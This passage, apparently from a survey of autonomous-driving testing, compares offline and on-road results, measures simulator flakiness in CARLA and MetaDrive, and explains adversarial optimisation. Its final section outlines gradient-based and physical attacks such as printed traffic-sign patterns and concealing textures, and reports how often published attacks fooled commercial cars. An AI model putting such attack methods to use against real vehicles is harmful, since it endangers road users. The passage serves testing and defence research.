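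Road tests started at the highest severity, and the team went down a level only after a failure. High-pass filtering, which keeps edges and removes smooth shading, had an average offline error of 0.10, measured as the mean squared change in steering-wheel angle in radians. This corresponds to a typical change of about 18 degrees. The offline error was nearly the same at every severity, but the car completed the route at severity 4 and collided after 96% of the route at severity 5. Artificial raindrops had an offline error of 0.80, or about 51 degrees, and did not cause a failure at the highest severity.

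Other camera perturbations also affected driving in ways that their offline errors did not predict. Pixelation had the same offline error as high-pass filtering and made the car oversteer after 72% of the route. Histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values, had an error of 0.65, and the car finished the route but with the most unsteady steering of any completed run. Smoke had its largest offline effect at severity 4 but caused a failure only at severity 5.

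For LiDAR, the main offline score was retention, the share of the original detections that remained after the perturbation. Randomly thinning the point cloud left 74% of detections on average, and the car still completed the route at the highest severity. Removing some of the laser beams left 75% but led to collisions at two of the three severities. Impulse noise left more than 96%, but the car failed at all three severities.

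During the road runs, Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that nearby vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections. In the runs that did not fail, the system detected vehicles within five metres at least 94% of the time. But the recording held five point clouds a second, and at 20 km/h the car covers 1.1 metres between clouds. If an obstacle vanishes for even one cloud, a path through it can become the planner's top-ranked option. They suggest that this flicker kept the planner from settling on a trajectory, but they did not report the planner's choices, so this is a plausible guess.

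Failures also clustered at particular places. With camera perturbations, many happened around the bends in the middle of the route, where the car turned too much or too little or drifted into parked cars. On a straight, clear stretch, the same steering error might have had no visible effect.

To compare the stages overall, the team used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For the camera network, offline error correlated with failure rate on the road at 0.56. For LiDAR, loss of detections correlated with failure rate at 0.40, while error in the obstacles' estimated positions had no clear relation to failures. None of the five camera tests with the highest offline error were among the five with the highest failure rate. This lack of overlap may mean little, because the results give one outcome per severity, and if the failure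 rate can be only 0 or 1, many tests tie for the highest rate.

### How far one street can be trusted

One run per severity is weak evidence that a perturbation is harmless. In the retraining experiment, the original network attempted the full street three times on wet ground and left the road once, collided once and finished once. The collision under high-pass filtering could likewise be due to chance variation between runs.

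The successful run with artificial raindrops does not show that the original network could drive in rain. With real raindrops, it failed in all three runs, after completing between 35% and 61% of the street. The artificial drops may not have resembled real ones closely enough, or the shorter route used for the camera perturbations may have been easier.

The team added one perturbed copy of each training image and retrained the network. The retrained network completed all 15 of its runs, which covered normal conditions, wet ground, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops. The original network completed four of 15.

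These tests used one vehicle on one 450-metre street with three curves and no lane markings, intersections or pedestrian crossings. The network had learned to drive on that same street. It had only eight main layers and output only a steering command, so a current end-to-end model that plans several seconds ahead may respond differently. The perturbations were fixed in advance, whereas an adversarial attack in closed loop can adapt to the car's movements. The results show that offline and road rankings can differ, but the correlation of 0.56 does not necessarily apply to other cars.

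Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) used many of the same image perturbations in an earlier simulation study, *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They trained a version of DAVE-2 that controlled both steering and speed, once in the Udacity simulator and once in Donkey Car. They tested each version on ten roads at five severities, so each success rate comes from 50 runs. The table compares five of their results with those from the street.

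| Perturbation | Offline steering error, street study | Result on the street | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False colour | 1.76 | Failed at severities 3 to 5 | 24% | 82% |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | Completed at severity 5 | 52% | 74% |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Failed at severities 3 to 5 | 66% | 98% |
| Snow | 0.21 | Completed at severity 5 | 30% | 96% |
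| Sharpening | 0.17 | Completed at severity 5 | 60% | 94% |

Snow was almost harmless in Donkey Car but among the worst perturbations in Udacity. The 2025 study attributes such differences mainly to how the simulated cars move. Udacity models wheel friction, while Donkey Car computes the car's new position directly from the commands. This would make the difference purely a feedback effect, but the two networks were also trained on different images, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

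The cars also failed in different ways. With increased colour saturation in Donkey Car, 27 of the 50 runs ended because the car ran out of time, and none because it left the road. A test that checked only for lane departures would have counted those 27 runs as safe.

The 2025 study also tested a different network offline, SegFormer, which labels every pixel of an image. Impulse noise cut SegFormer's accuracy score from 0.66 to 0.41, one of the two largest drops, while the driving networks still completed 96% and 100% of their runs. Sharpening left SegFormer's score at 0.66, but success in Udacity fell to 60%. Because the offline and driving tests used different networks, these figures show only that one network's offline score is a poor guide to how another will drive.

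### What an offline score can predict

Researchers knew long before the street tests that offline error is only weakly related to driving performance. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. They also found that choosing better validation data and a better error measure made the offline results considerably more informative.

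Offline and closed-loop results also agree only partly for newer models. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt 15 real intersections in a simulator and compared five end-to-end models on recorded drives and in closed loop. VAD had the lowest offline error, at 0.89 metres, but completed only 35% of its closed-loop scenarios. UniAD had an error of 1.08 metres and completed 47%. MomAD, which is meant to keep successive plans consistent, had the second-lowest error, at 0.98 metres, and completed about 30%. The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle did, so even the closed-loop test left out part of the feedback.

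AD-MLP ranked at the bottom in both kinds of test, with an offline error of 8.36 metres and only 1% of its scenarios completed. This camera-less model had the lowest error in the earlier comparison of viewpoints. Yu and colleagues attribute this kind of reversal to the data, because the widely used nuScenes dataset consists mostly of fairly straight driving, while their intersections require turns. An offline score can therefore reveal a very poor driver if the recordings include situations that the model cannot handle by carrying on as before.

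The camera results from the street follow a similar pattern. Among the perturbations fast enough for live use, the five with the highest offline errors all caused failures at several severities, while the eight with average errors below 0.10 caused none. In the wide range between, offline error did little to distinguish the perturbations that stopped the car from those that did not. For LiDAR, even a small offline effect did not mean a perturbation was safe, since impulse noise barely changed the detections but led to a failure every time.

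Better offline measures may narrow the gap. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes one that needs neither high-quality perception data nor a model of how other road users will behave. But a fixed recording can't show how the car would have recovered from its own error, so any score computed on one has to estimate that.

A team preparing the alley test can use offline replay to check, with little effort, whether a darker image or a misplaced obstacle changes the system's output at all, and to discard variants with extreme effects. Replay can't establish that the car will still enter the alley, because that depends on the difference between the costs the planner assigns to its options at the junction and on how the car corrects its position on the way there. The team therefore has to run the approach in closed loop, and do so more than once, because even a simulator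 may give different results for the same test.

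## Why a test aimed at one condition often misses it

Engineers who test a driving system run it forwards. They set up a street, and the sensors, perception, prediction and planning turn that street into a manoeuvre. Testers who want the car in the alley have to work backwards, from the planner's decision to a street that will produce it. Finding an input that gives a known result is called an inverse problem. If $T(x)$ again stands for everything that happens when test $x$ runs, the testers need a member of the set

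$$X_C = \{\, x : T(x) \text{ contains } C \,\}$$

where $C$ is the target condition. They can't write this set down for a learned driving system, because nobody knows how to run its networks and its feedback loop in reverse. In practice they pick an $x$, run it, look at what happened and try again.

### What the set of suitable tests can look like

Many different street scenes can lead to the same decision. The planner might choose the alley because of a roadblock, a queue of traffic or a false detection on the wide road. This gives testers more ways to trigger the decision, but not all of them make good tests. If the car turns towards the alley because the perception software briefly misclassified a shadow as a lorry, the false detection may disappear a moment later, and the planner may change its decision halfway through the turn.

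Some conditions have no input that triggers them. If a planner rejects roads narrower than 2.5 metres, for example, no roadblock will bring the car into a 2.2-metre alley. But a long run of failed tests cannot prove that a condition is impossible to trigger. After 10,000 random tests that all fail to trigger it, testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 possible tests would succeed.

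The suitable tests may also form thin strips or separate pieces. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* gives a grid of verdicts for lane changes by the built-in autopilot of CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. The tests varied two values, $u$ and $v$. One verdict dominated the grid at $u = 13.8$ and $u = 15$, was absent at 17.5, 18.8 and 19.4, and then appeared in a single test at $u = 20$, $v = 30$, where all four neighbouring tests had other verdicts. A tester who had found the large region would have had no reason to look for this lone point. The point may be a chance result, because CARLA can give different results for the same test.

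A test that almost triggers the intended condition often gives no hint about what to change. Someone who watches only the car sees it take the wide road every time, whether or not it came close to taking the alley. Testers of a modular stack may be able to read the planner's scores for the two routes and see the gap shrink, so they know they are adjusting the scene in the right direction.

Testers could instead try to learn from past runs which set-ups work. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict from the shape of a road whether a simulated car would leave its lane. One of the better models was right 70% of the time. Models trained on one driving program did worse on another, so knowing $X_C$ for one system may not help much with the next. The researchers also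 found a limit to how well the outcome can be predicted from the road alone.

A test can also miss its intended condition because the simulator sometimes doesn't build the scene the testers asked for. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it placed in the scene. *TARGET* (2023), which presents a tool that generates scenarios from written traffic rules, attributes most of the tool's failed runs to probable CARLA bugs. Wrong coordinates from the simulator made some vehicles start below the ground, which ended the simulation.

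### The odds of getting everything right at once

Suppose a scenario has six parameters, say the speeds and start times of three road users, and each has to fall in a window that covers 5% of its range. A random test succeeds with probability

$$0.05^6 = \frac{1}{64{,}000{,}000}$$

At five minutes a run, 64 million runs would keep one computer busy for about 600 years.

Those odds depend heavily on the lack of feedback. If every run showed which of the six values were wrong, testers could search all six ranges at once in steps of 5% and finish within 20 runs. Methods that steer a search towards a named condition try to recover some of this information.

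Treating the windows as independent can also make the task look harder than it is, because a cyclist who sets off late but rides faster may still arrive on time. If only the three arrival times mattered, each with a 5% window, the odds would improve to one in 8,000. It is therefore better to describe a scenario by what the car will encounter at the junction and work out the start times from that.

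On a test track, the crew may know which values they want but fail to hit them. If they hit each of the six windows independently with probability 0.8, they get all six right in $0.8^6$, or about 26%, of runs, and would need ten runs for a 95% chance of at least one correct set-up. To get the whole set-up right 90% of the time, they would have to hit each window more than 98% of the time. Errors with a common cause are less damaging. If the only error were a late start signal that spoiled all six values together, the success rate would stay at 80%.

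Small timing errors in a track test matter at driving speed. Suppose a dummy pedestrian sets off 7.2 seconds after the car passes a marker 100 metres away, when a car at 50 km/h would just be reaching the dummy. A car at 51 km/h would already be two metres past it. Testers can remove much of this error by letting the car's position trigger the dummy, but they still don't control how the car reacts. The Passat, for example, had three different outcomes on the same wet street.

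Randomness in the outcome adds to the number of runs. If a failure occurs with probability $p$ each time a test runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a failure appears in 30% of identical runs, testers need nine runs for at least a 95% chance of seeing it once or more. If the failure can occur only in the target condition, and the track crew achieve that condition in 26% of their attempts, testers need 37 attempts for the same chance.

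### How a simulator can vary when nobody changes anything

Simulators often have the track crew's problem too, even though a computer can set every value exactly. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) explain why in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*. The driving simulator CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a game engine. In each cycle, a game engine reads the inputs, advances the physics by a small time step and draws the picture. Many games make each time step as long as the last picture took to draw, which keeps play smooth on slow machines. The same simulated second can therefore be divided into different steps on a busy computer and an idle one.

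The engine also divides its work between processor cores, and the order in which they finish can change from run to run. This affects sums because computers round after each addition. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, since each addition rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds up to 101.

Chance and colleagues argue that, contrary to common belief, rounding alone does not make a simulation unrepeatable. The rounding error is the same every time if the program, hardware, settings and order of operations stay the same. If something else changes that order, rounding turns the change into a difference in position.

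Researchers repeatedly ran scenarios in CARLA and measured how far the path of each vehicle and pedestrian varied between runs. They considered a deviation of 1 centimetre acceptable for testing in a city, but the largest they saw was 59 centimetres. CARLA stayed within the limit only when the computer was using no more than 75% of its capacity and the run stopped at the first collision.

Whether a given deviation spoils an aimed test depends on how much deviation the target condition allows. Suppose another vehicle has to be within 25 centimetres of its intended place, and its position is normally distributed around that place with a standard deviation of 59 centimetres. It will be close enough in only about 33% of runs, compared with practically all runs if the standard deviation is 1 centimetre.

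### How often the outcome changes

A difference of centimetres matters less if it doesn't change whether the car passes or fails. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) checked how often a test's result changes when the test is repeated. They split the 25 routes of a standard CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios and ran each one ten times with TransFuser++, an end-to-end model with frozen weights. In 40 of the 128 scenarios (31.3%), the count for at least one type of violation differed between runs.

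In one of these scenarios, the car met another at a four-way stop. It drove through safely in some runs and hit the other car in others. Sometimes the two cars blocked each other, and in one variant of this the car tried to push through and hit the other car and a motorcyclist. The team suspect that slight differences in the vehicles' positions led to the different outcomes.

The figure of 31.3% overstates how often a test switches between pass and fail, because it also includes scenarios with one collision in some runs and two in others. In the most variable scenario, the car drove consistently, going through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA's collision count ranged from zero to five.

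A follow-up by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a newer CARLA version and 220 routes of about 150 metres, each built around one dangerous event. Of the 220 scenarios, 96 (43.6%) were variable. The scenarios were different from those in the earlier study, and the follow-up also counted driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic as a violation, which varied more than any other, so the result doesn't mean that CARLA had become less repeatable.

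One of these routes shows how a test can miss the condition it is aimed at. It was meant to make a vehicle on the right cut in on a three-lane motorway. In one run, that vehicle pulled ahead of the ego vehicle before cutting in, causing a severe collision that stopped the ego vehicle from continuing. In another, it began to cut in while still behind, and the collision was mild enough for the ego vehicle to recover and finish the route. The ten runs produced six different combinations of violations. A team that ran the test only once would have seen how the ego vehicle handles one of these two events, and might not have noticed which one it was.

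The follow-up also compared recordings step by step. All 220 scenarios differed between runs, and 217 of them differed within the first three observations, about a tenth of a second into the drive. The authors attribute this to how the simulator sets up the scene. A similarity score for the recordings fell below 10% after 12 seconds, but small differences can produce such a low score. It multiplies the similarities of all the observations and actions so far, and 12 seconds contain 480 of them. If each similarity were 99.5%, the product would fall to about 10%.

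In 124 of the 220 scenarios, all ten runs had the same violations even though their recordings differed. Most small differences did not change the verdict. However, the target condition may occur in some runs and not others even when the verdict stays the same. For example, a car may avoid a collision in all ten runs but enter the alley in only six.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated these two kinds of variation. They scored each run with fitness functions, which measure how close a test came to what the testers are looking for, such as the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and another car. They call a test soft flaky if this score varies between runs and hard flaky if the verdict changes. Even if the distance varies widely, the verdict stays the same as long as every run falls on the same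 side of the threshold.

The study covered five combinations of simulator and driving system, three in CARLA and two in BeamNG, a simulator that models how vehicle bodies bend. Depending on the combination and the fitness function, between 4% and 68% of the tests had notably different scores when repeated, and between 1% and 74% passed on some runs and failed on others. Tests that only checked whether a car stayed in its lane were the most stable. TransFuser, an end-to-end model, produced considerably more flaky tests than Pylot, a modular stack that includes neural networks, but one comparison cannot establish that end-to-end models are generally worse.

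Some of the variation looked like ordinary traffic. In one scene, the car narrowly avoided a cyclist in one run and hit the cyclist in the next. Another car drove normally in its first run, but in its fifth it left the road for no apparent reason, crossed into a car park and hit a building. Testers can discard runs like that one if they spot them, but both cyclist runs are plausible.

### Variation inside the driving system

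Replacing the simulator wouldn't remove every source of variation between runs, because message timing in Apollo and Autoware would still change the planner's input. Networks can also take slightly longer to process an image on some runs, so the next module acts on older data.

The two sources are easier to separate in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator. In the 2025 study, none of the 200 MetaDrive scenarios varied over ten runs, and in the follow-up, only 3 of 1,000 did. These results are consistent, because at a rate of 3 in 1,000, more than half of 200-scenario samples would contain no flaky scenario. When the team compared recordings from 1,500 MetaDrive scenarios, 71 differed between runs, and in nine of these the first difference was in the driving agent's action.

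MetaDrive has this stability, but its scenes are simpler. Its tests had no pedestrians or cyclists, and its driving agent was a small network that used distance readings instead of camera images. It would be better for testing how a planner chooses between two roads than whether a system recognises a roadblock in camera images.

### Making a run repeat

A program generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed, so reusing the seed makes the simulated drivers repeat their actions. This helps with deliberate randomness but has no effect on a race between processor cores or a bug in the collision sensor. CARLA users can also run the simulator in step with the driving system, keep the computer lightly loaded and stop at the first collision.

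Another easy measure is to start each scenario from a clean state. Osikowicz and colleagues found that MetaDrive did not reset properly when they followed its guide to run several scenarios in a row, so they reset it explicitly before each one, which fixed the problem. Nearly all the differences between CARLA runs began during set-up, so repairing that stage might make the runs much more repeatable, though the team did not try it.

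Huai and colleagues get around the timing problem in Apollo by testing the planner alone. They record the messages on the bus during a full simulation, then work out which combination the planner used to produce each trajectory. They can rule out any message that appeared after the trajectory, which narrows the search. They then feed the recovered messages to the planner and check that it plans the same path again. These small tests detected the faulty decisions behind all 658 collisions every time and cut the time to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%.

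Replaying recorded messages is probably the best remedy for a team that wants to examine one planning decision. It is less useful once the planner changes. If the new version chooses another path, the car would be somewhere else a second later, and the remaining messages would no longer describe what it would see. The method also requires separate modules and a way to record the messages between them.

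A perfectly repeatable simulation can also hide how narrow the condition is. If the car enters the alley in every run only because every position is identical to the last digit, a track crew will have trouble reproducing the result. Testers should therefore vary the set-up by amounts as large as the errors they expect on the track, and see how often the car still enters the alley.

### Agreement between simulators

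Repeating a test in one simulator shows how much the results vary at random, but not whether the simulator is systematically wrong. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran a lane-keeping system in three simulators on the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car left its lane in Donkey Car and BeamNG but not in Udacity.

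MultiSim runs every candidate road in two simulators during the search. It minimises a separate fitness score for each simulator, along with the difference between the two scores, so it favours roads that cause similar trouble in both. A failure counts as valid if it occurs in all three simulators in the study. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for a search in one simulator. An older approach, which searches in two simulators separately and then merges the results, reached 65%, so most of the improvement comes from using a second simulator.

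"Valid" overstates what agreement between two simulators shows. Both can model tyre grip wrongly in the same way and produce a failure that no real car would have. A real failure may also appear only in the simulator with the better physics, and this method would give it low priority. Agreement is good evidence that a failure does not come from a quirk of one simulator, which is useful to know before a team spends money on track tests, but it is weaker evidence that the failure will happen on a road.

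### Cutting a failing test down

A test that fails only some of the time is hard to debug, partly because much of it may be irrelevant to the failure. Delta debugging is a standard way to shorten such a test. It splits the input into parts, reruns the test with some of them removed, and keeps any smaller version that still fails. It stops when removing any single part would make the failure disappear.

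Removing parts of a scenario to find which ones a failure depends on works only if one run is enough to tell whether the failure is still there. Suppose a crash occurs in 30% of runs, and the program removes a parked van that has nothing to do with it. A single rerun will pass 70% of the time, and the program will wrongly conclude that the van was necessary. Nine reruns reduce the chance of that mistake to 4%, but require nine times as many runs for every part the program tries to remove.

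Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, run each shortened test repeatedly instead of relying on a single verdict, and use a statistical comparison to check that it still produces the same kind of failure about as often as the original. A faster version tries several reductions provisionally and repeats runs only to confirm one. Another version also looks for calm moments in the simulation where the shortened test can start.

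The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the removed parts had been adding irrelevant variation. Valle and colleagues tested an elevator dispatcher and a small mobile robot, so we don't yet know how well this carries over to cars. This finding fits the CARLA results, in which recordings drifted further apart the longer a run lasted. Removing traffic that plays no part in the alley test should leave fewer ways for the test to go wrong. Cutting off the beginning of the approach is riskier, because most of the autopilots Li and colleagues tested lacked determinacy.

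### Reporting how often something happened

Running a scenario repeatedly lets testers estimate its probability of failure instead of recording a single pass or fail. As a rule of thumb, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes a run. This is enough to find out whether a simulator has a serious problem, but ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate of any one scenario precisely. Three failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and ten passes are compatible with a rate of up to 26%.

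When it is impractical to run every test repeatedly, a trained classifier can pick out the tests that need repeated runs. Amini and colleagues built classifiers that predicted from a single run whether a test was flaky, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of 82% to 96% for three of their five combinations. Testers still need the repeated runs to estimate a probability.

Repeated runs can also distort a comparison between testing methods. Amini and colleagues compared two versions of random testing, one that ran each test once and one that ran it several times and kept the worst result. The second found between 12 and 888 more failures. A test that fails 10% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, so keeping only the worst result makes a test that rarely fails look the same as one that always fails. A fair report would give the number of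 runs along with the number of failures.

For a test aimed at one condition, a single failure rate still mixes up two things:

$$P(\text{failure and } C) = P(C) \times P(\text{failure} \mid C)$$

If the car enters the alley in three of ten runs and drives well each time, recording ten passes greatly overstates the evidence, because only three runs tested the alley. Three passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The team should report how often the car reached the alley and, separately, how often it failed there.

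Neither number applies directly to real roads. The variation in CARLA depends partly on how busy the computer is, so running the same test on a faster machine could change both numbers. To estimate how often a real car would enter the alley and fail there, the team would have to replace these accidental differences with a realistic model of how streets, drivers and sensors vary.

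## Adversarial optimisation of camera, LiDAR and text inputs

White-box testers can calculate which small change to the input would move the output towards the one they want, make that change, and repeat. Security researchers developed most of these methods to attack networks, so most of the evidence comes from attacks. Attackers and testers both search for an input that produces a chosen output, but testers must also consider whether that input could occur on a road where nobody is trying to fool the car.

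### Following the gradient

The search starts with a loss $\ell(x)$, a number that falls as the output for input $x$ gets closer to what the searcher wants. The gradient $\nabla \ell(x)$ gives, for every input value, how quickly the loss would rise if that value increased. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes one step against the gradient and changes every value by the full allowance $e$:

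$$x' = x - e \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))$$

On a linear model, no other change within that allowance lowers the loss further. In a real network, the gradient can be quite different by the end of the step, so one large step may overshoot. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, popularised projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

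$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla \ell(x_k))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest allowed input. If the limit is four grey levels per pixel and a pixel has gone from 100 to 105, the projection sets it back to 104. Researchers usually run the search several times from random starting points, because a single run can stop at an input that no small step improves.

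An untargeted search looks for any large change in the output. For a network $f$ that outputs a steering angle, the loss could be $-(f(x') - f(x))^2$, which falls as the new angle moves away from the original in either direction. A targeted search aims for a specific output $y^*$, so its loss could be $(f(x') - y^*)^2$. The targeted search is usually harder, because the untargeted one can push the output in whichever direction the network is most sensitive.

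The alley test needs a targeted loss. Suppose an end-to-end model scores several trajectories and drives the one with the highest score. With just the two roads to choose from, a suitable loss is

$$\ell(x) = s_{\text{wide}}(x) - s_{\text{alley}}(x)$$

which drops below zero when the model starts to prefer the alley. Before that point, it shows the testers how close they are. In a modular stack, the gradient may be lost in conventional code, for example where the software discards every detection below a confidence threshold. And an image that changes the preference in one frame may not keep it changed in the next 30, so a search over a whole drive also has to account for the car's motion.

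The allowed changes depend on the type of input. In a camera image, every pixel can change slightly. A LiDAR beam measures distance along a line, so an object placed in its way can shift the measured point along that line but not sideways. Researchers therefore often optimise the shape of an object instead of moving points freely. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed an object that hid a car from LiDAR detectors when placed on its roof. Text is made of discrete characters, so a search has to try substituting whole characters or words.

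### Searching from outside the network

Black-box testers can estimate the gradient by making small changes and observing the result. For input value $i$, they add and subtract a small amount $h$ and compare the two losses:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\ell(x + h u_i) - \ell(x - h u_i)}{2h}$$

where $u_i$ is 1 for that value and 0 for all the others. This takes two queries per value. DAVE-2's images have 39,600 values, so one estimate of the full gradient would take 79,200 queries, or 44 minutes at 30 images a second. Practical methods change many values at once in random patterns and average the results, which takes fewer queries but gives a rougher estimate.

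Flaky tests make this worse, because the formula divides any random variation by a small number. If the loss varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and $h$ is also 0.01, the estimated slope has a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is too noisy for a single estimate to reveal a true slope of 0.1. Testers can repeat each query or use a larger $h$, which may skip over the narrow region they are looking for.

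Attackers who can't query the system at all can optimise an input for a substitute, a similar network whose internals they know, and then try it on the real system. This can work because separately trained networks often learn some of the same brittle features. Results on real cars are much weaker than those on research models.

### DeepXplore and DeepTest

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) turned these ideas into a method for testing software. It takes several networks trained for the same task, starts from an input on which they agree, and follows the gradient towards an input on which one network disagrees with the rest. For driving, the researchers used three variants of DAVE-2 and allowed only changes such as different lighting or small black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. In their best-known example, slightly darkening the image changed the steering from left to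 right, towards a guardrail.

Testers who look for disagreement between networks don't have to label every new image with the right steering angle. But this method misses any error that all the networks share, and networks trained on the same data may well share errors. It also doesn't show which network is wrong.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) needs only one network. It alters recorded road images by, for example, blurring them, rotating them or adding fog and rain, and then checks that the steering stays about the same. If $\theta$ is the steering angle recorded for the original image and $\theta_t$ is the network's angle for the altered one, the network passes if

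$$(\theta - \theta_t)^2 \le \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}$$

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images and $\lambda$ sets the tolerance. The check assumes that the right answer hasn't changed. That is reasonable for light fog, but shifting the image sideways can make the car appear to be half a metre off its line, and then a good driver would steer differently.

Both projects also tried to raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates above a threshold. They borrowed the idea from conventional software testing, where a line of code that no test has run may contain a bug. The analogy is weak because a network's behaviour depends on which units are active together. A network with 100 units could reach full coverage with one image that activates all of them, although that image tests only one of the $2^{100}$ possible combinations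 of active and inactive units.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the measure in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* A search that favoured higher coverage found fewer defects and produced less natural-looking inputs. Coverage is even less useful for a test aimed at a given corner case, because activating a unit whose meaning nobody knows doesn't bring the car any closer to the alley. The consistency check has lasted better, and Lambertenghi and colleagues used a version of it in their offline tests.

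### From pixels to printed objects

An optimised pattern that works in an image file usually stops working once someone prints and photographs it. The printer can't reproduce every colour exactly. A detail that is one pixel wide at 10 metres is half a pixel wide at 20 metres, so it blends with its neighbours. Shadows, viewing angle and the camera's own processing change the values again. The original pattern had a large effect because thousands of tiny changes all pushed the output the same way, and after these alterations many of them cancel out.

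Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by optimising over the alterations as well. Their method, expectation over transformation, minimises the average loss over a distribution $D$ of viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions:

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\big[\ell(t(x'))\big]$$

Here, $t(x')$ is what the camera would record of the pattern $x'$ under conditions $t$. At each step, the search samples several conditions, averages the gradients computed under them and moves the pattern in the resulting direction. The team used this search to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. The pattern needs to be stronger than one designed for a single view, and the search does not make it robust to conditions that $D$ leaves out.

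In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to make a drone land on the wrong roof. Signs designed for a single image worked in 84% of cases on the images they were designed for but in only 48% on new ones, so their effect depended partly on the exact view. Signs designed for several images at once worked in 73% of cases on the images they were designed for and 71% on new ones.

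Others have used similar methods on objects that a car might encounter. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) applied random alterations while designing printed speed-limit signs, and reports that the signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving conditions. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) designed a texture to cover a whole car and hide it from systems that estimate depth with two cameras. The researchers applied it to a 3D-printed car at a scale of 1:30 and took 300 pairs of photographs with two phones. The car blended into the background in the resulting depth maps. A model that size is about 15 centimetres long, so the experiment leaves out many of the difficulties of covering a real car and photographing it in traffic.

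Testers can use expectation over transformation to make aimed tests more reliable. Suppose one roadblock position sends the simulated car into the alley every time if the crew places it to the centimetre, but only 40% of the time with realistic placement errors. Another position might work 90% of the time when placed exactly and 85% with those errors. A search that scores each position by a single exact run would choose the first, while a search that averages over the crew's likely errors would choose the second. Averaging takes more runs, but it accounts for the placement errors that make aimed tests miss.

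### Published sign attacks on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They chose three attacks that use printed patterns to hide a traffic sign from the software. Each had already worked on networks it was not designed for. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. On the original kinds of network, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, about as often as the published versions or more often.

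The team then tried the attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. Each attack had two versions, each optimised on a different substitute network. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations, each run three times. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

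Three failed attempts are weak evidence about any one combination, but the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed in all 84 attempts, so most of those attacks are unlikely to work even occasionally under the same conditions. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car. Each substitute network produced one of them, so neither network was better overall.

Part of the explanation may be that cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four models still behaved as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment of the approach, but a fake sign has to fool it only once. If $x$ is the chance of success in each of $m$ independent time windows, then

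$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1 - (1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and five windows, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a fake sign succeeds 97% of the time. A more detailed version of this calculation reduced the average success rates of the three hiding attacks on the networks they were designed for from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1%, and from 47.5% to 5.2%.

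Memory can't explain all of the failed attacks, though. The one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled did remember them. The low test speed may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. The team drove at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, which takes 22 seconds. An attack that succeeds in 90% of one-second windows would hide the sign for all 22 seconds only 10% of the time, but would hide it for a four-second approach at about 30 mph 66% of the time. The results show that these attacks don't transfer reliably, but may understate the risk at normal speeds.

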